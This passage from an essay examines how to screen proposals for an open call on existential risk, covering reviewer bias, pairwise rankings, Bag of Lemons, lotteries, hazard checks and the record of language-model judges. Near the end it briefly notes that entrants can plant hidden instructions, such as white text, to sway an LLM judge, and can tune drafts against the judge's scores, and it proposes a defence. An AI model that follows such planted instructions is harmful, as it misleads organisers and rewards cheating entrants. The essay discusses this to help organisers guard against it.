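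One judge also complained that half of the proposals they reviewed obviously had no chance, and many judges wanted more screening beforehand. Lever for Change's *Lessons from Our First Peer-to-Peer Review* describes how, in the competition's second round, the organisers added a stage in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals before the general panel saw any. According to Lever for Change's *An Extraordinary Group of Leaders, Thinkers, and Experts*, each applicant scores five proposals from the same field, then the general panel scores the proposals, and then a specialist matched to the project reviews it. Applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, but marking down only five can hardly improve their own chances.

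The scores only identified a top 200. MacArthur's board chose eight semi-finalists from that group, and the rules allowed it to use other criteria.

### How judges treat their own field and new ideas

Rescaling cannot help when a judge is harsh about some subjects and lenient about others. Boudreau and colleagues tested for this in a real grant competition on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers and gave each one 15 of the 150 short proposals at random. The judges scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it.

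Judges gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The closest judges scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant judges did. Because the researchers had assigned the proposals at random, closeness probably caused the difference. Specialists seem to notice more of a proposal's faults than other judges, who see its merits just as well. Counting only the closest specialists' scores would have moved the average proposal more than 30 places in the ranking.

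In a call on existential risk, a pandemic plan assigned to two virologists would therefore be at a disadvantage against a plan on a subject that none of the judges understands. The organiser could give every proposal the same mix of specialists and non-specialists, or rank the proposals separately by each group's scores and compare the lists. Leaving out the specialists would be a mistake, because Boudreau and colleagues found signs that the specialists' rankings were more meaningful.

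Very novel proposals also did badly. The researchers measured novelty by counting the pairs of subject keywords in each proposal that no earlier medical paper had combined. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals did much worse than the rest. A straight-line estimate, holding many other features constant, put the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel. This part of the analysis covers only proposals from inside the university, and the researchers could not assign novelty at random.

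Boudreau and colleagues think the judges misread ideas that did not fit what they knew, but could not rule out that highly novel proposals were worse on average. Even if they were, penalizing all novel proposals makes the best of them harder to find. Reserving a few shortlist places for the most novel proposals, which would compete only with one another, would reduce this problem.

Something similar may have happened in 100&Change. Several unsuccessful applicants told Abt Associates that the finalists looked like ordinary service projects, although the competition had asked for bold ones. These applicants were not neutral, but their complaint is consistent with the experiment.

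### Votes and pairwise comparisons

In a vote, judges name their favourites and the organiser counts the votes. This takes less work than rating every proposal, and if all judges have the same number of votes, it doesn't matter how harsh each one is. But a vote doesn't show how strongly a judge prefers one proposal to another. If the totals are visible during voting, early favourites can attract more votes, as probably happened on the forum in the Future Fund's competition.

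An organiser can use the Bradley-Terry model to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. The model gives each proposal a strength, and the probability that a judge prefers proposal A to proposal B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, judges should prefer A 75% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the judges' actual choices most likely.

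The model can also compare proposals that no judge has seen together. Suppose judges prefer A to B in three comparisons out of four, and B to C in two out of three. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit those results exactly, so the model predicts that judges would prefer A to C six times out of seven.

Judges can't compare all 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 proposals. A Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess, needs far fewer comparisons. In each round, the organiser pairs proposals with similar win-loss records, and proposals stay in after a loss. Each round takes 500 comparisons, so ten rounds take 5,000, about 1% of all the pairs.

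The saving is smaller than it sounds, since a judge has to read two proposals for each comparison. Ten rounds require 10,000 readings, twice as many as five ratings per proposal. Chance also has a large effect on the results of ten comparisons. A proposal with an even chance of winning each one will win at least seven about 17% of the time. An organiser would do better to stop after a few rounds, drop the proposals that have lost nearly every comparison, and use the remaining comparisons on the leaders.

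A ranking from comparisons also shows only which proposals are better than others, so the best of 1,000 bad plans would still come first. Judges may also compare proposals on different grounds, with one preferring the more ambitious plan and another the more practical one. *CrowDEA* (2020) presents a ranking method that allows for several viewpoints. Its experiment collected about 80 ideas for each of five everyday questions, such as how to make fewer people late for meetings, and assigned about 20 paid workers to each pair it tested. At that rate, comparing all 3,160 possible pairs of 80 ideas would take over 63,000 judgements per question, which is plausible for paid crowd workers but not for specialists in nuclear war.

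### Removing the worst first

An organiser can also ask judges to find bad proposals instead of good ones. Klein and Garcia (2015), in *High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons*, tested this on 48 ideas for making a university laboratory more productive. At least three members of an expert committee had already judged 19 of the ideas good or excellent. Three groups of about 20 past and present laboratory members then tried to identify those 19 for a financial reward.

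One group rated every idea from 1 to 5. Members of another group each had ten "stars" to give to the ideas most likely to be excellent, and members of the last group each had ten "lemons" to give to the ideas least likely to be excellent. Accuracy here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen good idea above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Average time per judge |
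|---|---|---|
| Ten lemons for the worst ideas | 0.89 | 24 minutes |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.74 | 75 minutes |
| Ten stars for the best ideas | 0.62 | 25 minutes |

Klein and Garcia argue that an excellent idea has to be good in every respect, which few judges can assess, while one serious flaw is enough to rule an idea out. A judge who knows nothing about a plan's cost may still see that it is illegal. With enough different judges, someone should be able to spot each kind of flaw.

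To handle 1,000 proposals in the same way, an organiser could split them into 21 batches and give each batch to 20 judges. At the speeds in the experiment, that would take 168 hours with lemons and 525 with ratings. The organiser would also have to choose the number of lemons, which affected accuracy in experiments with 850 people (Lukumon and Klein, 2023, *Crowd-sourced idea filtering with Bag of Lemons*).

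*When Crowds Give You Lemons* provides further evidence for this. It tested a version that also steers voters towards a wider variety of ideas. That version halved the pool and kept 94% of the top ideas. Three rounds that each did as well would reduce 1,000 proposals to 125 and keep about 83% of the best.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications when judging whether to fund them, but on only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap may be due to chance. If two reviewers each approved a quarter of the applications at random, the second would, on average, reject 75% of those the first rejected but approve only 25% of those the first approved.

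I would still be cautious about using lemons in a call on existential risk. The laboratory's members knew the place they were judging, and the method succeeded only in the sense that their judgments matched a committee's. Asking for flaws also puts strange proposals at a disadvantage, because an unfamiliar plan often looks flawed until somebody explains it. The engineer's proposal to make sugar in paper mills, for example, might get many lemons. If judges had to explain each lemon in one sentence, somebody could rescue the proposals that the judges had misunderstood.

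### Lotteries among the good

If judges can recognise bad proposals but cannot rank good ones, the organiser could have them eliminate the weaker proposals and then choose at random among the rest. Pier and her co-authors recommend this for research grants, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*.

A lottery saves time and gives a very novel proposal that passes the first cut the same chance as any other. But scoring can still be useful when reviewers agree little. Pier's team found an agreement of 0.08 between individual reviewers, and even that would allow scores to have a correlation of up to about 0.3 with real quality. If an organiser has 50 good proposals and money for ten, then at a correlation of 0.3 the ten with the highest scores would be better than ten random ones by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. Whether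 that justifies another round of reading depends on how long the round takes and how much the remaining proposals differ in quality.

Drawing lots also creates a fair experiment, because the winners and losers differ only by luck. A few years later, the organiser can compare the two groups to see whether funding helped good proposals produce more prototypes or published results.

### Choosing criteria and combining them

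All of these methods depend on what the judges think they are judging. Cecilia Conrad, who led 100&Change, explained in Nonprofit Quarterly that the competition needed criteria that would suit any field. Most of those criteria would also suit existential risk, but "verifiable" would not, because nobody can verify that a plan prevented extinction. Judges could instead consider whether anyone can check the plan's intermediate steps.

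Funders who work on existential risk often use three other criteria. One is the size of the effect, meaning how much the risk would fall if the problem were solved. Tractability is how much of the problem extra work would solve. Neglectedness is how little other people are already doing about it. They fit together in one calculation:

good done per extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar)

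The units cancel, which is a good reason to multiply the three numbers. Many competitions add their scores instead. For example, University of Illinois' *Judging* describes a contest that adds marks out of ten for novelty, feasibility and scalability. The choice can reverse the order of two proposals:

| Proposal | Size | Tractability | Neglectedness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-sufficient city under the sea | 10 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 90 |
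| Stored respirators for power and water workers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 |

If the organiser adds the scores, the undersea city wins on its huge benefit, even though hardly anyone could build it. The respirators win easily if the scores are multiplied instead.

Multiplying a proposal's scores together is right only if the scores are proportional to what they measure, so that a 6 means twice as much as a 3. If each extra point means ten times as much, for example, the scores are logarithms and the organiser should add them, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. Most judging forms have no definition of what a point means. Adding one before scoring starts would probably prevent more mistakes than using a more sophisticated formula.

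Neglectedness needs particular care, because people sometimes neglect an idea for good reasons. It is also the hardest criterion for non-specialists to judge, since they need to know what others have tried. The organiser could ask specialists to score neglectedness and tractability, and let a wider panel score the size of the effect.

It is better to ask judges for the probability and size of any harm a plan might cause than to add a safety score to its other scores. The expected harm can then be subtracted from the expected benefit. Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of reducing a risk by one unit and a 5% chance of increasing it by ten. Its expected benefit is 0.3 and its expected harm is 0.5, so on average it increases the risk by 0.2 units. A judge asked for a safety score might still give it 8 out of 10 because the chance of harm is only 5%, and that score would help the plan win. If several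 funders could each pay for the plan alone, the most optimistic one may fund it even when the others think it harmful. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, is a reason to require the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm by a wide margin.

### The hazard check

An information hazard can do harm even if nobody carries out the plan, so the organiser has to check for it separately from the risk of backfiring. A useful model is *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It gives funders of biological research a set of questions in three steps.

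In the rapid screen, the funder asks whether laboratory research involves any of the following:

- pathogens known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic
- changes to a biological agent that would make it more able to cause harm on a large scale
- agents whose ability to spread widely or cause severe harm is unknown

If none applies, the proposal needs only the ordinary safety reviews. If any does, the funder assesses in detail how much harm could result and how likely it is, including whether malicious people could repurpose the knowledge. Such research should go ahead only if the applicants can show that they will work safely, that they have minimised the remaining risk, that the public will benefit substantially and soon, and that no safer research could achieve the same thing.

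The last step is to reduce the risks that remain. For example, the funder checks whether the researchers have a plan for reviewing sensitive results before publication, and whether they will pause work and report any unexpected dangerous finding.

An organiser could adapt the rapid screen to other risks by asking whether an entry names a specific weak point in something that many lives depend on, or gives hard-to-find steps for causing harm. The question about unknown agents is worth keeping in some form, because a reader who doesn't understand an entry well enough to call it safe should pass it to somebody who does.

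NTI recommends doing the whole review, including the rapid screen, only for shortlisted proposals, after the funder has assessed their merit. This saves work and suits a funder whose few reviewers are used to confidential material. An open call has many more readers, so the rapid screen should happen during triage, and only the detailed assessment should wait for a shortlist. Screening 1,000 entries at one minute each takes about 17 hours.

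A few people who know the relevant dangers and have agreed to keep what they read confidential should read each proposal before it goes to the judges, a public forum or an LLM judge run by an outside company. One reader's concern should be enough to hold a page back for a day or two, but not to reject the proposal. A small group can then decide by majority.

Most flags will be false alarms. If 5 of 1,000 entries are hazardous, and the screen catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag about 54 entries, only 4 of them hazardous. The detailed assessment must therefore be able to clear an entry quickly, and nobody should treat a flagged author as a suspect.

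Usually the organiser needs to withhold only part of an entry. The judges could read the paper-mill engineer's full plan for making sugar without the appendix that names the most vulnerable factories. A specialist who has read the appendix could tell them whether it supports her claims. The organiser can make this easier by asking authors, on the entry form, to put sensitive details in a separate file. MacArthur told applicants that it might make parts of their applications public, which would be a poor rule for a call on existential risk.

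The organiser should promptly and privately tell the author which pages the judges will not see, that the rest of the entry is still in the competition, and whom to ask before publishing any of it. This is preferably done by phone, because a written explanation of why a page is dangerous can itself be dangerous. The author should also have a chance to reply, since she may know that the details have been public for years. If she has already posted them, a private request to take them down is better than a public one, which would draw attention to them.

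## How well language models screen proposals

Twelve judges per proposal would give fairly reliable scores, but few organisers can find that many. A language model can read every entry twelve times in an afternoon. However, all twelve readings share the model's mistakes, so the scores can be very consistent and still wrong.

### Scoring, comparing and advising

An LLM judge can score proposals one at a time, usually against a rubric that defines each score. This takes only one reading per proposal, and it allows every proposal to fail if all of them are bad. The model can also compare two proposals and pick the better one, but this doesn't show whether either is good enough. Or it can make a recommendation and leave the decision to a person.

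After removing the many repeats from their 2024 experiment with machine-generated research ideas, Si and colleagues needed to rank the rest. They tested several methods on 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. Models were poor at predicting reviewers' scores but better at choosing between two papers. The researchers therefore ran a Swiss tournament in which the model picked the winner of each pair of proposals. Each win earned one point, and the totals after five rounds gave the ranking.

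For 1,200 papers this takes 3,000 comparisons. About 37 papers will win all five rounds, so points alone can't identify a top ten. A good paper may also lose a round. If the model picks it over each opponent 71% of the time, it has only an 18% chance of winning all five.

After one round, the ten top-ranked papers had an average review score 0.56 points higher than the bottom ten. The gap was 1.73 after five rounds and 1.30 after six. Si and colleagues chose five rounds because that worked best on these papers. Each group had only ten papers, so the larger gap at five rounds was probably partly due to chance.

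### From finished papers to new ideas

To test their language-model judge, Si and colleagues rewrote accepted and rejected papers as project proposals, paired them at random and asked the model which one the conference had accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%, though both models are now long out of date.

The judge did much worse on ideas that nobody had carried out. Expert reviewers had scored 49 ideas by human researchers and two sets of 49 by the machine, and models then had to tell the top quarter from the bottom quarter. The best judge was right 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One half of the human reviewers predicted the other half's verdicts 56.1% of the time. With roughly 70 ideas in the test, the differences between these three figures are too small to show that the reviewers beat the models. It is fairer to conclude that neither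 could reliably rank the ideas.

The drop from 71% to 53% is probably because a finished paper is written around what worked, so even a version rewritten as a proposal contains hints about what worked. An entry to an open call is much more like the untested ideas.

One of the researchers also picked the best machine-generated ideas by hand. Only 17 of his 49 choices were among the 49 the tournament had selected. The expert reviewers gave his selection an average overall score of 5.34 out of 10, compared with 4.85 for the tournament's.

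### Order, length and polish

LLM judges can favour whichever proposal comes first in the prompt. An organiser can detect this by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the model picks a different proposal the second time, each gets half a point. This doubles the number of comparisons, but five rounds for 1,000 proposals would still take only 5,000.

Models can also favour wordy text and text they wrote themselves, according to earlier research cited in *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the machine's ideas averaged 1,186 words and the humans' 902, so a judge biased towards longer text would have favoured the machine's ideas. A strict word limit helps reduce the effect of this length bias.

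Polished writing is harder to deal with, because clear writing is often a sign of clear thinking. Si and colleagues had a model rewrite every idea in the same style, and one of the researchers checked that this hadn't changed the content of the human ideas. In a small test, experts then did no better than chance at telling which ideas came from a machine. Rewriting would help an engineer who writes awkward English, but it could also remove an unusual practical detail that makes her plan work, so the original should stay available to whoever makes the final decision.

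### Where the judges stand in 2026

*InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that searches papers, websites and computer code for evidence for or against an idea. A language model then simulates five reviewers with different backgrounds, who score the idea for clarity, novelty, feasibility, validity and significance. The system hides some of the evidence from each reviewer, to imitate a person who doesn't know everything, and then combines their reviews into a decision.

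Qiao and colleagues tested InnoEval on 217 ideas taken from papers submitted to two AI conferences in 2025. The conference's decision again counted as the correct answer. The conferences rejected 138 of the 217 papers, so a judge that always answered "reject" would be right 63.6% of the time.

| Task | Simplest strategy | Best rival system | InnoEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the conference accepted an idea | 63.6% (always "reject") | 65.4% | 75.6% |
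| Choose between a rejected idea and a highlighted one | 50% (guess) | 74.4% | 80.8% |
| Choose between two ideas one grade apart | 50% (guess) | 60.0% | 63.0% |

The first row slightly understates how useful InnoEval is. It did only modestly better there than always answering "reject", but it found many good ideas, which always rejecting can't do. The last row is closer to the choice an organiser faces at the end of screening, and there InnoEval was wrong more than a third of the time. With 200 pairs, its three-point lead over the best rival could easily be chance.

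The same underlying model predicted the conference's decision only 40.6% of the time without the search and the simulated reviewers, so an organiser who pastes entries into a chatbot and asks for a verdict should expect much worse results than the table shows. The low score also suggests that the model had not simply memorised the decisions, which were public before its release.

InnoEval costs $0.42 per idea and can process about 100 an hour, so 1,000 proposals would cost $420 and take about ten hours. That is cheap enough to run it on every entry that passes triage.

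Five experts also scored 60 of the ideas, and InnoEval's scores correlated with theirs at above 0.5 on all five qualities. The correlation was highest for clarity and lower for significance, the quality that matters most in a call on existential risk. Qiao and colleagues tested the system only on AI research, where it can search a huge and recent literature. It would find far less on a plan to keep paper mills on standby.

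Acceptance decisions and expert ratings are opinions, formed before an idea is tested or without any test. In a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, published in 2025, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. New reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the humans' ideas, and the machine's earlier lead disappeared. The original reviewers had overrated the machine's ideas before they were carried out, and a judge trained to agree with those reviewers would have learned to overrate them too.

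### When the model advises a person

MIT Solve runs yearly contests for projects with a social purpose. It was receiving more applications and had limited staff time, according to its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve to test whether a language model could help people with the first screening (*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 2025).

The experiment used 48 entries to a 2024 contest on health equity, and 228 screeners judged whether entries met a minimum standard. Each screener was randomly assigned two of three conditions: working alone, seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or seeing that recommendation with a written reason. According to a UMass seminar notice, there were 3,002 screener-entry pairs, or about 63 screeners per entry.

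Screeners who saw the model's advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the model failed an entry on a matter of judgement, screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to follow it if they saw a written reason, but reasons made no difference when it failed an entry on a matter of fact.

This is the opposite of what an organiser needs if people are to catch the model's mistakes. Readers can check a factual claim against the application, but they have little to check a judgement against except the model's fluent argument for it. Lane and colleagues point out that this argument is not a record of how the model reached its verdict. The same process generates the argument and the verdict, and it can produce a plausible reason for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one.

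The effects were the same for 156 community screeners and 72 "experts", whom Lane and colleagues defined as MIT Solve's employees, sponsors or reviewers. Experience with the contest therefore did not reduce the effects, but a doctor judging a medical device might still be less affected.

The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. When the model failed an entry on a factual criterion, screeners who clicked more on its advice were more likely to overrule it, especially if they could read its reasons. Lane and colleagues take this as a sign that screeners were scrutinizing the advice. It could equally mean that screeners who already disagreed with the model clicked more because they were looking for reasons to overrule it.

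Whether the extra rejections were correct is a separate question. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later account by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that both groups with AI advice did better than people working alone. Adding written reasons to the AI's recommendation made people more likely to follow it but didn't improve their decisions, and may have led them to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article in the trade magazine iStart, describes screeners going against the decisions of an expert panel. If that panel was the standard, "better" means closer to the panel's decisions, and the panel couldn't know which entries would succeed any more than the screeners could.

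According to its own *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve later used a tool that estimates each entry's probability of advancing and sorts the entries into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". The "To Review" category is sensible because it sends people to the entries where the model's prediction is uncertain, but it doesn't help a strange proposal that the model fails with high confidence. An organiser could have people read a random sample of the failed entries, and could hide the model's reasons until each judge has recorded a verdict.

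### When the entrants have a model too

Many entrants now use a language model to think of ideas and to choose among them. Huang and colleagues tested whether it matters at which stage people use the model. They gave 148 teams of three students 40 minutes to invent a product by combining two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. The teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes checking the result. Some teams had a model only while collecting ideas, some only while choosing, some throughout, and some never. A fifth group had it while collecting ideas but was warned not to rely on it.

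Four professionals with experience in innovation or design rated the proposals without knowing which team had written them. Teams with early access averaged 4.88, teams with late access 4.52 and teams without a model 4.39. Moving the same 15 minutes of access from the first stage to the second therefore lowered the average rating by 0.36 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Teams with access throughout did as well as those with early access. The difference between early and late access is only just significant after the researchers' planned correction for multiple tests, and it is not significant under the strictest alternatives.

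Teams with early access to the model had about 20 written ideas to choose from instead of 4, and they submitted about three proposals. Late-access teams had 4 ideas when they reached the choosing stage, and then asked the model for more. By then they had too little time to compare new ideas properly, and sometimes one member added the model's text without showing it to the others. Only 5% of the text they submitted matched anything they had before the choosing stage. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without a model, with no detectable gain in average quality.

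The gain from early access is about what the best-of-many-draws model predicts. Huang and colleagues calculated that keeping the best two ideas from 20 instead of from 4 should add 0.46 points, and they observed a gain of 0.49. The calculation assumes that the best ideas are always chosen and that the machine's ideas are as good as the students', so the close match is partly luck.

Organisers can't control when entrants open a chatbot, but they can ask each entrant for one proposal and a sentence on each alternative they rejected. This gives entrants a reason to collect ideas early and discard most of them. Crediting them for each idea encourages the opposite. Huang and colleagues found that adding 0.1 points per proposal was enough to make late access to a chatbot look better than no access.

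Ten leading language models also scored the same proposals. Their scores agreed with one another, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the professionals' scores. The models' scores correctly reflected the benefit of having access to a model. However, the professionals rated teams with early access 0.59 standard deviations higher than teams with late access, while the models rated the two groups equally. This is partly because the professionals marked teams down more than the models did for padding a submission with extra proposals, but most of the gap remained after allowing for that.

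The professionals agreed only modestly among themselves, so their ratings are also an imperfect standard. Even so, agreement among ten models is weaker evidence than it appears. An organiser who tests an LLM judge by its overall correlation with human scores could get a reassuring 0.61 even if the judge misses a difference that people can see.

### An impact of a trillion

In early 2026 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum published a script that ranks the site's posts by expected benefit per character. The script has Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how many people, animals or digital beings a post's main idea could help if it is right. The model also estimates how novel the idea is, and how plausible it is if it is a claim or how feasible if it is a solution.

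The published values fit a simple formula:

score = (potential impact × plausibility or feasibility × novelty) ÷ a divisor for the post

Each post has the same divisor in every list where it appears. The divisor must depend on more than length, because a short advertisement for a mentorship has a divisor of about 620,000, the number of characters in a long novel.

One good reason to multiply the estimates is that a plan with a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe may be worth more than a certain small improvement, while readers' votes tend to reward what is pleasant to read. Authors can also see which estimate lowered their score. But multiplying works only if the errors in each estimate are small compared with the real differences between posts.

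In the list for digital beings, the estimated impact ranges from a million to 10^20. Feasibility and plausibility vary by a factor of about 200, and novelty by a factor of only about two, so novelty barely affects the ranking. The top post, which argued that digital minds will hold nearly all future welfare, scored 1.34 trillion, and the second scored 3,455. The top post would have ranked first even if the model had estimated its impact to be a hundred million times lower.

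The estimate of 10^20 is arbitrary. The post's estimate was about 10^58 digital minds, and a judge that used this number would have given a score 10^38 times higher. Nothing in the post can be used to determine which estimate is right.

On the list for animals, a theoretical framework for making decisions under uncertainty ranked second, ahead of a more practical proposal, a call offering $7 million for research into killing farmed fish humanely. The framework had an impact of a trillion and a feasibility of about 0.1%, compared with 500 million and about 5% for the call. The framework was nearly 50 times less feasible by the model's estimate, but it ranked higher because its impact was 2,000 times larger.

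Suppose the model's estimates of impact are typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction (a standard deviation of two powers of ten), independently for each post. If one post has ten times the impact of another, the model will put them in the right order only 64% of the time. If it has 10,000 times the impact, the model will be right 92% of the time. Estimates like these can separate an attempt to stop a pandemic from an improvement to a newsletter, but they can't reliably rank two plans against pandemics. The model will also probably have overestimated the impact of a post at the top of a long list.

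The list for humans looks more sensible. The model capped impact at 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive, and gave that value to four of the top six posts. Feasibility, novelty and length then decided most of the order. First place went to an interview about preventing mirror bacteria, artificial microbes that immune systems might fail to recognise. An organiser could copy this by sorting proposals into a few broad impact classes and ranking them only within each class.

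The decimals also make the scores look more precise than they probably are. The model gave the same feasibility, 0.00286, to the mentorship and to a proposal for an international convention on AI, though the two plans have little in common. The script's creator disagreed with some of the results and advised people not to rely on them alone, which seems right. The rankings might help readers find a post that everyone had overlooked, but it would be a mistake to use them to allocate money.

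### When an entry costs nothing

The language models that make screening cheap also make it cheap to submit entries. Suppose a model can write an entry for ten cents, and each entry has a one in 1,000 chance of winning $5,000. The expected prize is $5, fifty times the cost. Someone could submit 1,000 entries for $100, and an organiser would need about 100 hours to read them.

Such entries also reduce the share of good submissions on the shortlist. In the earlier example with 10 good submissions among 1,000, the shortlist had 8 good submissions and about 50 bad ones. If 9,000 worthless machine-written entries had also arrived, the same screen would have passed about 500 bad submissions in total, and only about one in 64 on the shortlist would have been good.

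Funders and software projects have already had to respond to AI-written submissions. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health said that some researchers were submitting large numbers of applications, possibly written with AI, and that one had sent more than 40 in a single round. It limited each lead researcher to six applications a year and said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' own original ideas.

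The limit works for the NIH because universities vouch for their researchers, so nobody can easily apply under several names. An open call has no such check. Its organiser could verify identities, but this would discourage people with good reasons for staying anonymous, such as an engineer describing a weakness in her employer's plant. A milder option is to require one verified phone number per entry. The organiser could also wait to ask for full identification until just before paying.

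The rule about AI authorship is much harder to enforce. Once Si and colleagues had put all the ideas in one style, experts couldn't tell which came from a language model, so a ban would mostly catch people who admit to using one. It would also exclude someone who had a good idea and used a model only to write it in English.

The project behind curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, began paying people for reports of security flaws in 2019. By 2025 many reports were false and apparently machine-written, and the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, said only about one in twenty described a real flaw. Curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 but continued to accept reports. AI tools had also helped the project, which in 2025 fixed dozens of real bugs that a researcher had found with them. The problem was that the prospect of a reward made it worthwhile to submit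 reports that nobody had checked.

Security reports are fairly easy to test, because a programmer can try to reproduce the flaw, but false ones still took up too much of the curl developers' time. Plans to prevent extinction can't be tested this way. An organiser who copied curl would replace the cash prize with a grant for winners to work on their idea, which is much less attractive to somebody who doesn't intend to do the work.

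Entry fees directly raise the cost of submitting many proposals. At $5 an entry, sending 1,000 would cost $5,000, as much as the sender could expect to win in prize money. Terwiesch and Xu's model recommends free entry when the organiser wants one excellent idea, but it doesn't account for the work of reading entries. A deposit refunded to everyone who passes triage would keep entry free for serious people. It would still exclude some people without a bank card, and an honest entrant would lose the deposit if a hurried reader rejected their strange plan, so it would be worth offering a few free places or a right of appeal.

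LLM judges can help organisers handle large numbers of entries, but spammers can tailor their entries to the judge. If the organiser uses a popular model, an entrant can ask the same model to score fifty drafts and submit the highest-scoring one. An entry can also contain hidden instructions to the judge, such as white text on a white page. Converting every entry to plain text and having a person read the winners prevents the crudest tricks.

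### Judging ideas that nobody has approved before

A model trained on past decisions to judge proposals learns to favor what past judges liked. In the study by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers' overall scores for ideas had a correlation of 0.85 with their ratings of excitement and only 0.10 with their ratings of feasibility. A model trained on those overall scores would learn to almost ignore feasibility, and a test of its agreement with the reviewers would count this as success.

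Past decisions are also sometimes wrong about the kind of idea an open call is looking for. In early 2024, ICLR rejected the paper on Mamba, a design for language models that became famous after its publication in 2023. A model trained on that conference's decisions would have learned to treat Mamba as a bad idea. Qiao and colleagues show that InnoEval rates Mamba favourably, but this is weak evidence that it can identify good ideas, because the model behind it came out two years later and was probably trained on a great deal of text about Mamba's success.

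Training a model on results can work better than training it on approval. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of AI research ideas and recorded which idea in each pair had performed better in experiments. Leading models did no better than guessing at picking the better performer. A model trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs, and able to search published papers, chose correctly for 77% of the pairs it had not seen. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64% and experts scored 49%.

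That is the most encouraging evidence for LLM judges, but it depends on thousands of known results. No such results exist for whole plans to reduce existential risk, though they do for parts of plans, such as how quickly factories have switched to new products, how often countries have kept treaties and how long stored equipment has lasted. A model trained on such records might be able to judge the engineering in the paper-mill plan, but probably not the politics.

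Before relying on a language model to judge proposals, an organiser can at least test whether it gives unfamiliar ones lower scores. The organiser could take twenty plans that specialists already respect, remove any well-known names, and rewrite each plan in the vocabulary of another field without changing its content. If the scores fall, they depend partly on familiar language. A harder test would use good ideas that appeared after the model's training ended, so that its training data could not include people's reactions to them. Few such ideas appear in any one year, and someone would still have to decide which were good.
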